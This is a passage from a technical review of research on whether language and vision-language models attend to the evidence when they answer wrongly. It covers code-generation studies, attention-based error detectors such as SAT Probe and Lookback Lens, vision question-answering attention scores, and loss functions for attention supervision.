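| Attention to the right word, but a wrong interpretation of it | 25 |

One task, for example, was to write a function that counts the matching pairs in two lists. CodeGen wrote a function that only tests whether the lists are equal, and "count" was not among the highest-scoring words.

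In the largest group, of 25 programs, the model attended to the right word but misunderstood it, as when it wrote the factorial in place of the Bell number. That leaves 32 programs, or 15% of the sample, in which the model did not attend to something important. Most of the other errors, such as undefined variables and infinite loops, had no visible connection with attention.

The five patterns fitted 54 of CodeGen's 172 wrong programs (31%) but only 3 of GPT-4's 39 (8%). With so few GPT-4 programs, its true share is uncertain (the 95% interval is about 3% to 20%) but probably lower than CodeGen's. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may interpret prompts differently. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 solved the tasks that a weaker model fails by skipping a word, so its remaining errors were of other kinds.

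Kou and colleagues looked for these patterns only in wrong programs, so we don't know how often they occur in correct ones. If attention to an important word is also missing in 15% of the correct programs, the pattern has no connection with errors. The researchers also knew what had gone wrong in each program before they looked at its map. With F1 scores of around one half, most maps leave out several marked words, and someone who already knows the error can easily find an omission that fits it. Such judgements are flexible. In the earlier version, the researchers examined 20 wrong programs by CodeGen and concluded that attention could explain the errors, whereas in the larger sample, with fixed categories, it could explain 31% of them.

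GPT-4's results suggest that the missing rate is high. Its attention also disagreed with the programmers', but most of its programs were correct. If the random sample reflects the mix of the 920 wrong programs, GPT-4 wrote about 170 of them. With one program per task, its error rate would be roughly 15%, so low agreement with programmers must have been common among its correct programs too. A direct test would mix right and wrong programs, hide from the annotators which were which, and have them judge every attention map by the same categories.

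Comparing whole models doesn't replace this test. The 2023 version found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with programmers (p = 0.553 with one perturbation measure and 0.866 with the other). But with only five models, an exact rank test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed, so the result can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

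### Likeness to human gaze in reading comprehension

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) included both right and wrong answers in their study of reading comprehension, *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They recorded the eye movements of 23 native English speakers who read film plots of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. They used three kinds of model: LSTMs (recurrent networks), convolutional networks (CNNs), and XLNet, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text. For each kind they took the nine best trained models and averaged their attention over the words.

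For each of 32 plots, Sood and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the distributions of human gaze and model attention. They correlated this divergence with the number of models, out of nine, that answered the question correctly. A negative correlation means more models were right where their attention was more like human gaze.

| Nine best models | Accuracy on the validation set | Rank correlation | p-value |
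|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.37% | −0.73 | below 0.001 |
| CNN | 82.58% | −0.72 | below 0.001 |
| XLNet | 91.00% | −0.16 | 0.381 |

The LSTMs and CNNs, the two older kinds of network, clearly answered correctly more often when their attention was more like human gaze. The choice of plots probably exaggerates this link. Sood and colleagues deliberately picked 16 plots on which most of these networks had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded, and leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation. Different people also read the two sets. The difficulty of the plots could also contribute to the link, since a hard question may both change how people read and make a model fail.

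The XLNet data are too weak to show that human-like attention does not matter for transformers. Sood and colleagues report that all nine XLNet models always answered correctly, but at least one model must have missed at least one question, because the correlation of −0.16 could not be calculated if accuracy never varied. Even so, the models made hardly any errors that misplaced attention could have accompanied. A fair test would need plots on which XLNet itself often fails.

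Sood and colleagues found that LSTM attention was significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet attention, although XLNet answered more questions correctly. Part of the difference in similarity to gaze may come from how they built the attention maps. For XLNet they used only the last layer and took the highest weight for each token, while the LSTM weights came from a mechanism that compares the words of the plot directly with the question. Still, one model can perform better than another even when its attention looks less human.

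### Predicting factual errors from attention to the question

Other researchers have trained detectors to predict errors from attention weights, without comparing models with people. The detectors must separate wrong outputs from right ones, so their performance depends on both rates. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a right output higher than a wrong one. The flag in the first invented example has an AUROC of 0.60 if ties count as half.

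Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a detector called SAT Probe on their finding about attention to names. For each head, it takes the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the constraint, such as a player's name. If the name has several tokens, it uses the highest weight, because the distinctive part can be anywhere in the name. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, the models attended mostly to "Oubre". A logistic regression combines the weights from all heads into the probability that the answer is correct.

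They tested the probe on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. One baseline was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. Another was the popularity of the person or thing in the question, which they estimated by the number of site links on its Wikidata page. The AUROC scores for the largest model, Llama-2 70B, were:

| Question | Attention | Confidence | Popularity | Attention and confidence |
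|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's year of birth | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |

Attention predicted errors well above chance for every type of question. It was a better predictor than the model's confidence on two types, equally good on one and worse on four. On questions about basketball players, 34% of the model's answers were wrong. The error rate was 73% in the fifth of answers with the lowest SAT Probe scores and 6% in the fifth with the highest. Confidence separated the same answers better, with error rates of 88% in the least confident fifth and 1% in the most confident.

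The popularity column helps test whether fame produces both high attention and correct answers. For football teams, attention added almost nothing to what popularity already predicted. For films and songs, attention was a much better predictor than popularity, so fame as measured here cannot be the whole explanation. However, the number of site links only approximates how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, and a better estimate might reduce attention's advantage.

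Combining attention and confidence often gave the best predictions, because the two missed different errors. The model was sometimes confident and wrong while paying almost no attention to the constraint, and sometimes it attended to the constraint and still failed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that attention alone does not explain all failures.

Attention has two practical advantages over confidence. First, it gives a separate score for each requirement in a question, such as a book's author and publication period, while confidence gives one number for the whole answer. These separate scores varied in quality; for Llama-2 70B, SAT Probe reached 0.88 in predicting whether a word began with the requested letter, but only 0.60 in predicting whether a named person had won a Nobel Prize. Second, in the two smaller models, attention from the first half of the layers was usually enough to predict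 failure, so a system could abandon an answer that was likely to fail and save about half the computing time on it.

These scores come from probes trained and tested on the same type of question. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on a mixture of question types, the scores for the two smaller models changed little. For Llama-2 70B they fell more, from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 on football teams, where popularity alone did better. The attention pattern that accompanies an error therefore seems to depend partly on the type of question.

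### Predicting statements that the source text does not support

The Llama-2 questions required the model to recall facts. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined errors that models make even when the correct information is in the prompt, for example when a summary adds a detail that is not in the article. They suspected that such errors happen when a model attends too much to its own output and too little to the source text.

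For each head and each generated token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average attention weight per prompt token, and A(new) is the average per token the model has already generated. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its weight on a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.20 on 50 generated tokens. The averages are 0.0008 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.0008 / 0.0048, or about 0.17. The head puts most of its weight on the prompt, but a generated token gets, on average, five times as much as a prompt token. The ratio is therefore meaningful mainly when compared with the same head's ratio at other times.

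Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of output and trained a logistic regression on the averages from all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The training data were 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its judgements agreed with human ones in 97% of 70 sampled summaries. About half of the summaries contained an error.

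They compared the detector with a classifier that used the model's hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) and with a separate model trained on about 731,000 examples to judge whether one text supports another. The AUROC scores below are for detectors trained on question answering. "Marked passages" are either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. "Fixed chunks" are eight tokens long and may mix supported and unsupported text, as they would in practice.

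| Detector | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, summaries | Fixed chunks, same task | Fixed chunks, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Separate text model | – | 0.77 | – | 0.57 |

The lookback ratios did about as well as the much richer hidden states when the passages were marked. With fixed chunks, the hidden states were clearly better on the task they came from, but their scores fell more when they were applied to summaries. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and consider better transfer the main advantage of attention. However, hidden states transferred slightly better from summaries to questions when the passages were marked (0.85 against 0.82). A score of 0.66 is only a little better than the invented flag's.

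Transfer between models is harder because one model's heads have no natural counterparts in another. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that estimates the ratios of the smaller model's 1,024 heads from those of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's 1,600 heads, then applied the smaller model's detector without retraining. In the transfer from questions to marked summaries, it scored 0.74, while a detector trained on the larger model scored 0.84. *LEMON* (2026) also learns from attention maps and aims to monitor new language models without retraining.

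Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose between outputs. At each step, the model wrote eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector selected the one that looked best supported. On a set of 1,000 news summaries that the detector had not been trained on, the share without errors rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The separate text model achieved 59.0% when used the same way, while the hidden-state classifiers brought no improvement. This confirms that the ratios carry useful information about errors, but it does not show that low attention to the source causes them, because the method selects among finished candidates without changing any attention weights.

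### Why a trained detector can work where human judgement fails

The code study required more human judgement about where a model should attend than the detectors did. Kou and colleagues needed programmers to mark every important word, whereas SAT Probe needs only the position of the constraint, and Lookback Lens only the point where the prompt ends and the output begins. Training the detectors on labelled errors sets the size and sign of each attention head's weight.

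The direction matters because heads have different functions. Suppose, in another invented example, that one head puts 0.30 of its weight on the evidence region when the answer is right and 0.10 when it is wrong, while another head does the reverse. The average is 0.20 in both cases, so a rule based on average attention cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A logistic regression can separate them perfectly by giving the first head a positive coefficient and the second a negative one.

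A trained detector can also pick up signs of error unrelated to missing information. Attention may change because a name is unfamiliar, a question is hard or an answer has become long. If models make more errors late in a long summary and also attend less to the article there, the lookback ratio would predict errors even if more attention to the article would not prevent any of them. Such a signal is as useful as any other for deciding which answers a person should check, but not for repairing errors by steering attention. The detector's coefficients do not show whether changing the attention would prevent the errors it predicts.

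## Whether misplaced attention accompanies errors in vision models

For images, people can mark the evidence region by drawing a box around the object or text a question is about. Studies using such boxes have found only a weak link between misplaced attention and wrong answers, and the strength of that link depends on what the question asks.

### Scoring attention at each step of a question

*AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that compares attention with the objects needed at each step of answering a question. For example, answering "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" requires finding the jeans, then the girl wearing them, and then looking for a bag to her left.

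Chen and colleagues took their questions from GQA, a dataset that annotates each photograph with its objects, their attributes and their relations, and each question with a program that lists the steps to the answer. They sorted these steps into eight operations. For example, "select" finds all objects of a category, "query" reads an attribute such as colour, and "relate" connects objects by their positions or actions. The annotations give the bounding boxes that each step requires.

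The score, called AiR-E, is the average value inside the box after subtracting the map's mean from every pixel and dividing by the map's standard deviation. A score of 0 means the object gets no more attention than the average pixel, and a score of 2 means it gets two standard deviations more. If a step needs only one object, the score is that of the highest-scoring box. If it needs several groups of objects, the score is the mean over the groups.

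Dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the information about how concentrated a map is. In the earlier example with six patches, the almost uniform map A would score 1.18 and map B 1.38, although B puts twice as much weight on the evidence. AiR-E therefore measures where a map peaks but reflects little of how much weight the evidence gets.

For a human baseline, 20 people wore a headset with an eye tracker, read a question, looked at the photograph for three seconds and answered. Chen and colleagues chose 1,422 questions whose relevant objects covered at most 4% of the image, so that people had to search for them. The participants answered 77.64% correctly, and misplaced attention did accompany their errors. Their gaze scored higher for right answers than for wrong ones in all eight operations, for example 4.17 against 2.03 for "query" and 2.72 against 1.86 for "compare".

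The models were less consistent. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, correlated the attention score with performance across questions. Performance is the share of correct answers for people and the score given to the correct answer for models. The four machine columns show versions of one model, UpDown, that differ in what they attend to and how they compute attention weights.

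| Operation | People | Objects, soft | Objects, transformer | Grid, soft | Grid, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.205 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.171 |
| compare | 0.329 | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.210 |
| filter | 0.051 | −0.022 | 0.090 | −0.084 | −0.152 |
| or | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.174 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| query | 0.282 | 0.331 | 0.298 | −0.017 | −0.024 |
| relate | 0.210 | 0.058 | 0.041 | −0.170 | −0.139 |
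| select | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0.063 | −0.084 | −0.100 |
| verify | 0.270 | 0.121 | −0.027 | 0.066 | 0.270 |

The highest correlation for people is 0.329. Most machine correlations are close to zero or negative, but object-based attention reaches 0.331 for "query". A correlation of 0.33 is modest, as attention then accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance.

The grid versions divide the photograph into equal cells and spread attention over them. In the object-based versions, a detector first proposes regions that probably contain objects, and the model spreads its attention over those regions. Because the evidence covers at most 4% of the image, most grid cells show background, while a choice among objects is much more likely to hit the right one. The object-based versions therefore had higher average attention scores, between 1.05 and 3.24, compared with −0.17 to 0.73 for the grid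 versions. In the correlations, however, the grid versions did equally well on "and" and "compare".

The grid versions also performed better than their attention would suggest. On "and" questions, soft grid attention had an attention score of almost 0, but its performance was 0.592, compared with 0.604 for soft object attention. The model must have got much of what it needed from the wording of the question or from weight spread thinly over the whole image. UpDown has only one attention step, so these figures don't apply to current vision-language models.

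Chen and colleagues also changed the attention of a trained UpDown model. Random attention maps lowered its accuracy by 7.39% and maps of the true evidence raised it by 8.00%, so attention clearly affected the answers. However, the model answered only 51.31% of the questions in one GQA test set correctly. Even if the 8.00% gain is in percentage points, most of its errors would remain with perfect attention.

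In the extended study's examples, a model can answer correctly without attending to the evidence. Sometimes the likely answer is easy to guess, as when the model has to say whether a bowl is made of paper. It can also look at the wrong boy, who happens not to wear glasses either. Other examples show the model answering wrongly even though it attends to at least some of the evidence. It attends to a distant policeman but fails to recognise him, or attends to only one of the two objects it needs.

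Comparisons between trained models also show that accuracy and attention do not always improve together. Chen and colleagues retrained UpDown with an earlier form of attention supervision, which takes its targets from objects mentioned in text. Accuracy rose from 51.31% to 52.96%, but the attention score fell for all eight operations. Their own method, which supervises attention at every step, raised accuracy to 53.46% and improved the attention score for seven of the eight operations.

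### When the model attends to the evidence and still fails

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing But Not Believing*, asked whether newer vision-language models overlook the evidence when they answer wrongly. They used Visual CoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each question. The questions were about text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics, where the evidence may be a single line. They counted any image patch that overlapped a box as evidence.

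Liu and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads in each layer and compared the layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and the next layers concentrated on the question. From about layer 16, attention to the image became sparse and fell mostly on small regions that matched the boxes. Even in the deep layers, an image token received less attention on average than a text token.

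The layers whose attention best matches the boxes differ between models. Liu and colleagues measured each layer's match by AUROC on 100 examples. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best four layers were in the middle and averaged 0.92. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best seven were between layers 49 and 56 of 64 and averaged 0.88, compared with 0.73 over all layers. In Google's Gemma 3 models, layers that matched well recurred at intervals.

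For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues split the questions by whether the model had answered correctly, then plotted each layer's average attention to patches inside and outside the boxes. In six models and on all four types of image, the deep layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues use "seeing but not believing" to describe a model that attends to the evidence but answers wrongly. In one example, a model asked to read the text on a Logitech product answered "nano receiver", although its deep layers attended to the correct text. It probably gave that answer because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in its training data.

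This is good evidence against the idea that wrong answers generally come from failing to find the evidence, but it does not show that attention is equally good in right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues show the two cases as curves and give no figure for the gap between them. They also do not report how often attention was misplaced in each group, which the comparison of error rates described earlier requires.

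Average attention can hide a large difference in how often attention is misplaced in right and wrong answers. Suppose an evidence patch gets five times as much attention as other patches when the model finds the evidence, and half as much when it does not. If the model finds the evidence in 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the evidence patch gets on average 4.55 times as much attention as other patches in right answers and 3.20 times as much in wrong ones. Both averages are well above 1, so the model appears to find the evidence in either case, even though attention is misplaced in 40% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones.

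Attention can also be misplaced when AUROC is high. If an image has 1,000 patches and 20 of them are evidence, an AUROC of 0.85 means that about 147 other patches receive more attention than a typical evidence patch. The 20 patches with the most attention could therefore include few evidence patches. This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues found so little overlap between the top patches and the boxes in TreeBench, although they also used different models and questions.

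### Highlighting what the model already attends to

If a model attends to the evidence but makes too little use of it, making the evidence more prominent should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method called Visual Evidence Augmentation, which requires no training:

1. On about 100 examples with boxes, find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the evidence. This step is necessary only once per model.
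2. Run the model on a new image and question, and average the attention of these layers over the image patches.
3. Remove isolated bright patches. If a patch has more than ten times the score of its brightest neighbour, replace its score with the neighbours' average.
4. Smooth the map and use it to darken the image. A pixel with score e between 0 and 1 keeps a fraction 0.5 + 0.5 × e of its brightness, so the brightest part of the map stays as it was and the darkest loses half.
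5. Ask the question again with the darkened image and an instruction to pay particular attention to the highlighted region.

They measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, and averaged it over the four types of image.

| Model | Model that supplied the map | Original image | Highlighted image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | 11.1 |
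| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.4% | 54.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | itself | 73.4% | 78.4% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | itself | 69.3% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | itself | 56.6% | 61.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | itself | 69.3% | 75.3% | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 83.2% | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 82.9% | 3.6 |

The average gain from highlighting is 5.67 points. The largest gain, for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, is weak evidence that the model had seen the relevant part of the image, because its attention map came from Qwen. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took more memory than the researchers' graphics processor had, so they used Qwen's maps for those models. The four models that used their own maps gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, equal to 11% to 21% of their original errors. These models contained usable information about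 where the answer was, but most of their errors remained after highlighting.

Part of the gain could also come from the new instruction to use only words from the picture, which alone could produce more exact matches on questions about printed text. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that asked the model to focus on the relevant evidence, and it changed exact match by less than one point in every model, but it did not include the rule about words. They report no run that combined the new instruction with the original image. The form of the highlight did matter, since leaving out the smoothing lowered the score by 5.12 points in a separate test.

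### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar count

Some errors occur because the model has learned what the answer usually is. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five models identified every subject and gave every count correctly on the unaltered images. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven types of subject, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the original image. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

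Several further tests suggest that remembered knowledge causes the errors. Writing the subject's name into the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the parts of the models that turn images into vectors. It determined the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders' output already contained the information about the extra leg before the language model processed it.

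This classifier shows only that the encoder's output contains the count, not whether the language model attended to the extra leg. Memorised knowledge could override a leg that the model attended to, or it could keep the model from attending to the leg at all, and the model would answer "four" in either case. Outsiders also cannot run such a test on closed commercial models, so the result has to come from models other than the five in the main comparison.

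Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of expected wrong answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the model to give the familiar answer. The result is also consistent with misplaced attention, because an image without a background has less irrelevant content for the model to attend to.

One type of image in the study involved no outside knowledge. The models had to count the shapes in a grid cell that broke the pattern of the other cells. They counted correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong counts followed that pattern. A model that attended to a neighbouring cell instead of the right one might make the same mistake, so attention maps would be particularly informative here.

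### Failing to recognise and failing to know

When a question depends on facts outside the picture, a model can also get it wrong because it hasn't learned those facts. It may attend closely to a photograph of a moth and recognise the species, but not have learned where that species lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used a short series of tests to sort errors on such questions in four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

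They first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct person, place, brand or species, then asked the same about three wrong names. A model that said yes only to the right name had recognised the subject. If it still answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" A correct answer this time means the model knew the fact but could not retrieve it from the image.

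The ranges below cover the four models. One dataset asks about plants and animals, and the other about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it, but failed even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
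| Answered the original question correctly | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

In most cases, the largest group of errors is those where the model recognised the subject but lacked the fact needed to answer, which more attention to the image cannot supply. The success rates are low partly because the researchers removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank image.

When a model answers correctly only if the question names the subject of the image, it may be recognising the subject too late. Vo and colleagues cite two studies which concluded that models recognise the subject only after the layers that would retrieve the fact. In that case, the attention map could look normal.

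The researchers acknowledge that confirming a name is easier than producing one, so a model may pass the check even if it recognises the subject too coarsely to answer a detailed question. Some apparent gaps in knowledge may therefore be failures to see enough detail. The tree also has a branch for poor image quality, but the table omits its examples, which the researchers made by blurring or compressing images until the model stopped recognising the subject.

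Vo and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the outcome before the model wrote its answer. In predicting whether an answer would be correct once the model had recognised the subject, classifiers using hidden states from the end of the prompt scored 62.7, those using attention weights scored 50.5, and random guessing scored 29.6. These scores are the area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. The attention weights connect nearby tokens at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether attention to the image was misplaced.

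Finally, they used the predictions to choose a remedy, and GPT-5 then repaired the image, named the subject, rewrote the question or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points, and in most settings the supplied facts contributed the most. These gains depend on GPT-5's knowledge as well as on the predictions, but they fit the finding that missing facts were the most common problem.

### The case that the evidence gets too little weight

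A rival hypothesis, which motivates some recent training methods, is that errors arise when grounding heads (the attention heads that locate the part of an image a question refers to) give the evidence too little weight. The results of Liu and colleagues do not rule out this hypothesis, for two reasons.

They averaged over all heads in a layer, which could hide a failure in a few grounding heads. They also compared the evidence with the rest of the image, which doesn't show how much weight the evidence gets relative to the text. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the text and 10% on the image, with 6 of those 10 points on the evidence. The evidence then gets more weight than the rest of the image, but only 6% of the head's total. Highlighting could help such a model by raising that share. "Seeing but not believing" and "too little weight" would then describe the same error, the first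 by comparing the evidence with the rest of the image and the second by comparing it with the whole input.

The experiments with UpDown also support the hypothesis to some extent, because giving the model the correct attention map improved its answers. Chen and colleagues compared attention maps within six pairs of models and found that, in every pair, the maps were most similar on questions that both models got wrong. In one pair, the rank correlation was 0.698 when both were wrong, 0.610 when both were right and 0.569 when only one was right. They infer that the same eye-catching objects mislead different models.

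Two models could also have similar maps and wrong answers because both find the right object but fail to recognise it. In soft object attention, "query" questions had the highest attention scores of the eight operations but the lowest performance, which Chen and colleagues attribute to poor recognition. To separate the two explanations for the similarity, one would have to check whether the shared peak lies on the evidence.

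Even if grounding heads differ clearly between right and wrong answers, image difficulty could be the cause, since small print and crowded scenes make the evidence harder to find and to read. Comparing right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty would reduce this problem.

### Errors for which misplacement is a usable sign

Low attention to the evidence is most informative when the answer is visible in a small part of the image and hard to guess. In AiR, this describes "query" questions, such as what colour a particular table is, which produced the strongest correlations for object-based attention. A correct guess is less likely on these than on yes-or-no questions, so a model that overlooks the table will usually fail. Grid-based attention produced correlations near zero on the same questions, which suggests that how well low attention indicates an error also depends on the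 type of attention map.

Questions that need several objects are another suitable case. "Compare" was the only operation for which the correlation was above 0.2 for people and all four versions of the model. Each object needs its own score, because a high score for one can hide inattention to another. In one example from Chen and colleagues, answering correctly required both a van and the people with a bag. One model attended to the people and missed the van, another did the reverse, and both answered wrongly.

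For text in documents and photographs, highlighting the evidence can correct some errors. This doesn't show that low attention can identify those errors in advance, because the deep layers also favour the evidence when the answer is wrong.

When a familiar object has an unusual number of parts, attention to the whole object does little to explain a wrong count, because a model can attend to an animal and still report the usual number of legs. A useful map would have to distinguish the extra leg from the others. For questions that require outside knowledge, the recognition check is a better first test than an attention map. If the model can confirm the species of a moth but can't give its habitat even when provided with the name, the error comes from missing knowledge.

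## Training objectives that move attention toward a target

Attention supervision trains a model on two losses at once:

total loss = task loss + λ × attention loss

The task loss measures errors in the output. For a language model it is usually the next-token loss, which is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. The attention loss measures how far an importance map is from its target map, and the weight λ sets how much that distance adds to the total loss. Only training uses the target maps, so the finished model runs as fast as one trained without them.

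The argument for a second loss is that the task loss contains little information about where to attend. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) describe next-token prediction as a weak and indirect signal for learning this. For example, if a vision-language model has to count how often two lines cross, a target map can mark where the crossings are, while the correct answer "3" gives only their number.

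Not every training example needs a target. In *QCAP-VQA*, Zhao, Moreira and colleagues (2026) used targets from automatic segmentation to train a model that answers questions about medical images. They computed the attention loss only for examples with a usable target, and gave more weight to those where the best candidate region had a higher score.

### Matching the whole map

Suppose an image has four patches and the evidence is in patches 2 and 3, so the target is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Before supervision, the model's attention is (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), mostly on a distractor in patch 1. After some training it is (0.05, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05).

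The most direct attention loss is the KL divergence described earlier, the sum of t × ln(t/m), where t is the target weight and m is the model's weight. Training reduces it from 1.61 to 0.57. The loss is still considerable even though 90% of the weight is now on the evidence, because patch 3 has only 0.10 instead of 0.50.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use this loss with a target they build by marking the relevant patches, blurring the marks slightly and scaling the result to sum to one. For an object with a bounding box, they mark only the patches along the box's centre line. This mostly keeps the corners, which are often background, out of the target.

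Swapping the two maps changes the KL divergence. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) uses the swapped version, the sum of m × ln(m/t), with importance maps from a convolutional network. If the model in the example put all its weight on patch 2, the original version would be infinite because patch 3 would get no weight, while the swapped version would be only ln 2, or 0.69. The swapped version therefore penalizes gaps within the evidence less. It penalizes weight outside the evidence much more, and becomes infinite if any of that weight falls where the target is exactly zero, so the target needs small positive values everywhere.

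Squared error is another option. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) trains models on eye-tracking maps of charts and multiplies the squared error at each position by 1/(1.1 − G), where G is the gaze value. The factor is 0.91 where nobody looked and 10 where the gaze value is 1. This emphasis depends on scaling the gaze map so that its peak is near 1. If the map instead sums to one over hundreds of patches, G is usually tiny and nearly all the factors are close to 0.91.

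Cross-entropy compares attention with a mask that is 1 inside the evidence region and 0 outside. If the mask is scaled to sum to 1, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so both losses train the model the same way. *Robust Reasoning Segmentation for Open-World MLLMs without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Liu and Chen, 2025) uses binary cross-entropy, which treats each position as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Because attention weights sum to 1, they cannot all be close to 1 inside a region of several patches, so this loss never reaches zero. It is lowest when the weight is spread evenly over the region.

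### Rewarding total weight on the evidence

A mass loss depends only on the total attention in the evidence region, not on how that attention is distributed within it. This total is the evidence mass g, and the loss is −ln g. In the example, g rises from 0.20 to 0.90 and the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11.

| Loss | Before training | After training | At the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (target, model) | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0 |
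| Mean squared error | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.48 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| −ln of evidence mass | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0 |
| −ln of evidence mass, capped at 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

When the target is spread evenly over the evidence region, the KL divergence equals the mass loss plus a penalty for uneven attention within the region. After training, the mass loss is 0.11, from the weight still outside the region, and the penalty is 0.46, from the imbalance between patches 2 and 3. Before training, those two patches had equal weights, so the penalty was zero and the KL divergence equaled the mass loss.

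The two losses also change the scores that go into the softmax differently. For KL, the push on each patch's score is t − m. After training, this is −0.30 for patch 2 and +0.40 for patch 3, so further training would even out the attention between them. For the mass loss, the push on a patch inside the region is m × (1/g − 1), which is +0.09 for patch 2 and +0.01 for patch 3, so further training would favour patch 2, which already has more attention.

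An even spread makes sense when the model needs every part of the evidence, for instance to follow a line from one end to the other. The mass loss is better suited to a mask that is too large, because the model can concentrate on the useful patches within it. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose the mass loss for this reason in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*. Their masks come from a segmentation model, and they merge candidate regions so that the masks are more likely to include too much than too little.

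The mass loss is a poor choice for a question that compares two objects, because the model can make the loss small by attending to only one of them. A separate mass term for each object would fix this. If patches 2 and 3 showed two different objects, the loss after training would be −ln 0.80 − ln 0.10, or 2.53, and most of it would come from the object that received less attention. Deng and colleagues also show their trained model missing a blurred pet bed in the background, and suggest that concentrating attention may bias a model against weak visual signals.

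They also compared the two kinds of loss on four benchmarks that the models had not been trained for. Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 63.0 before further training and 58.8 after training on the next-token loss alone. Adding cross-entropy against the scaled mask lowered the average to 53.7, while adding the mass loss raised it to 65.0. The ranking was the same for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B.

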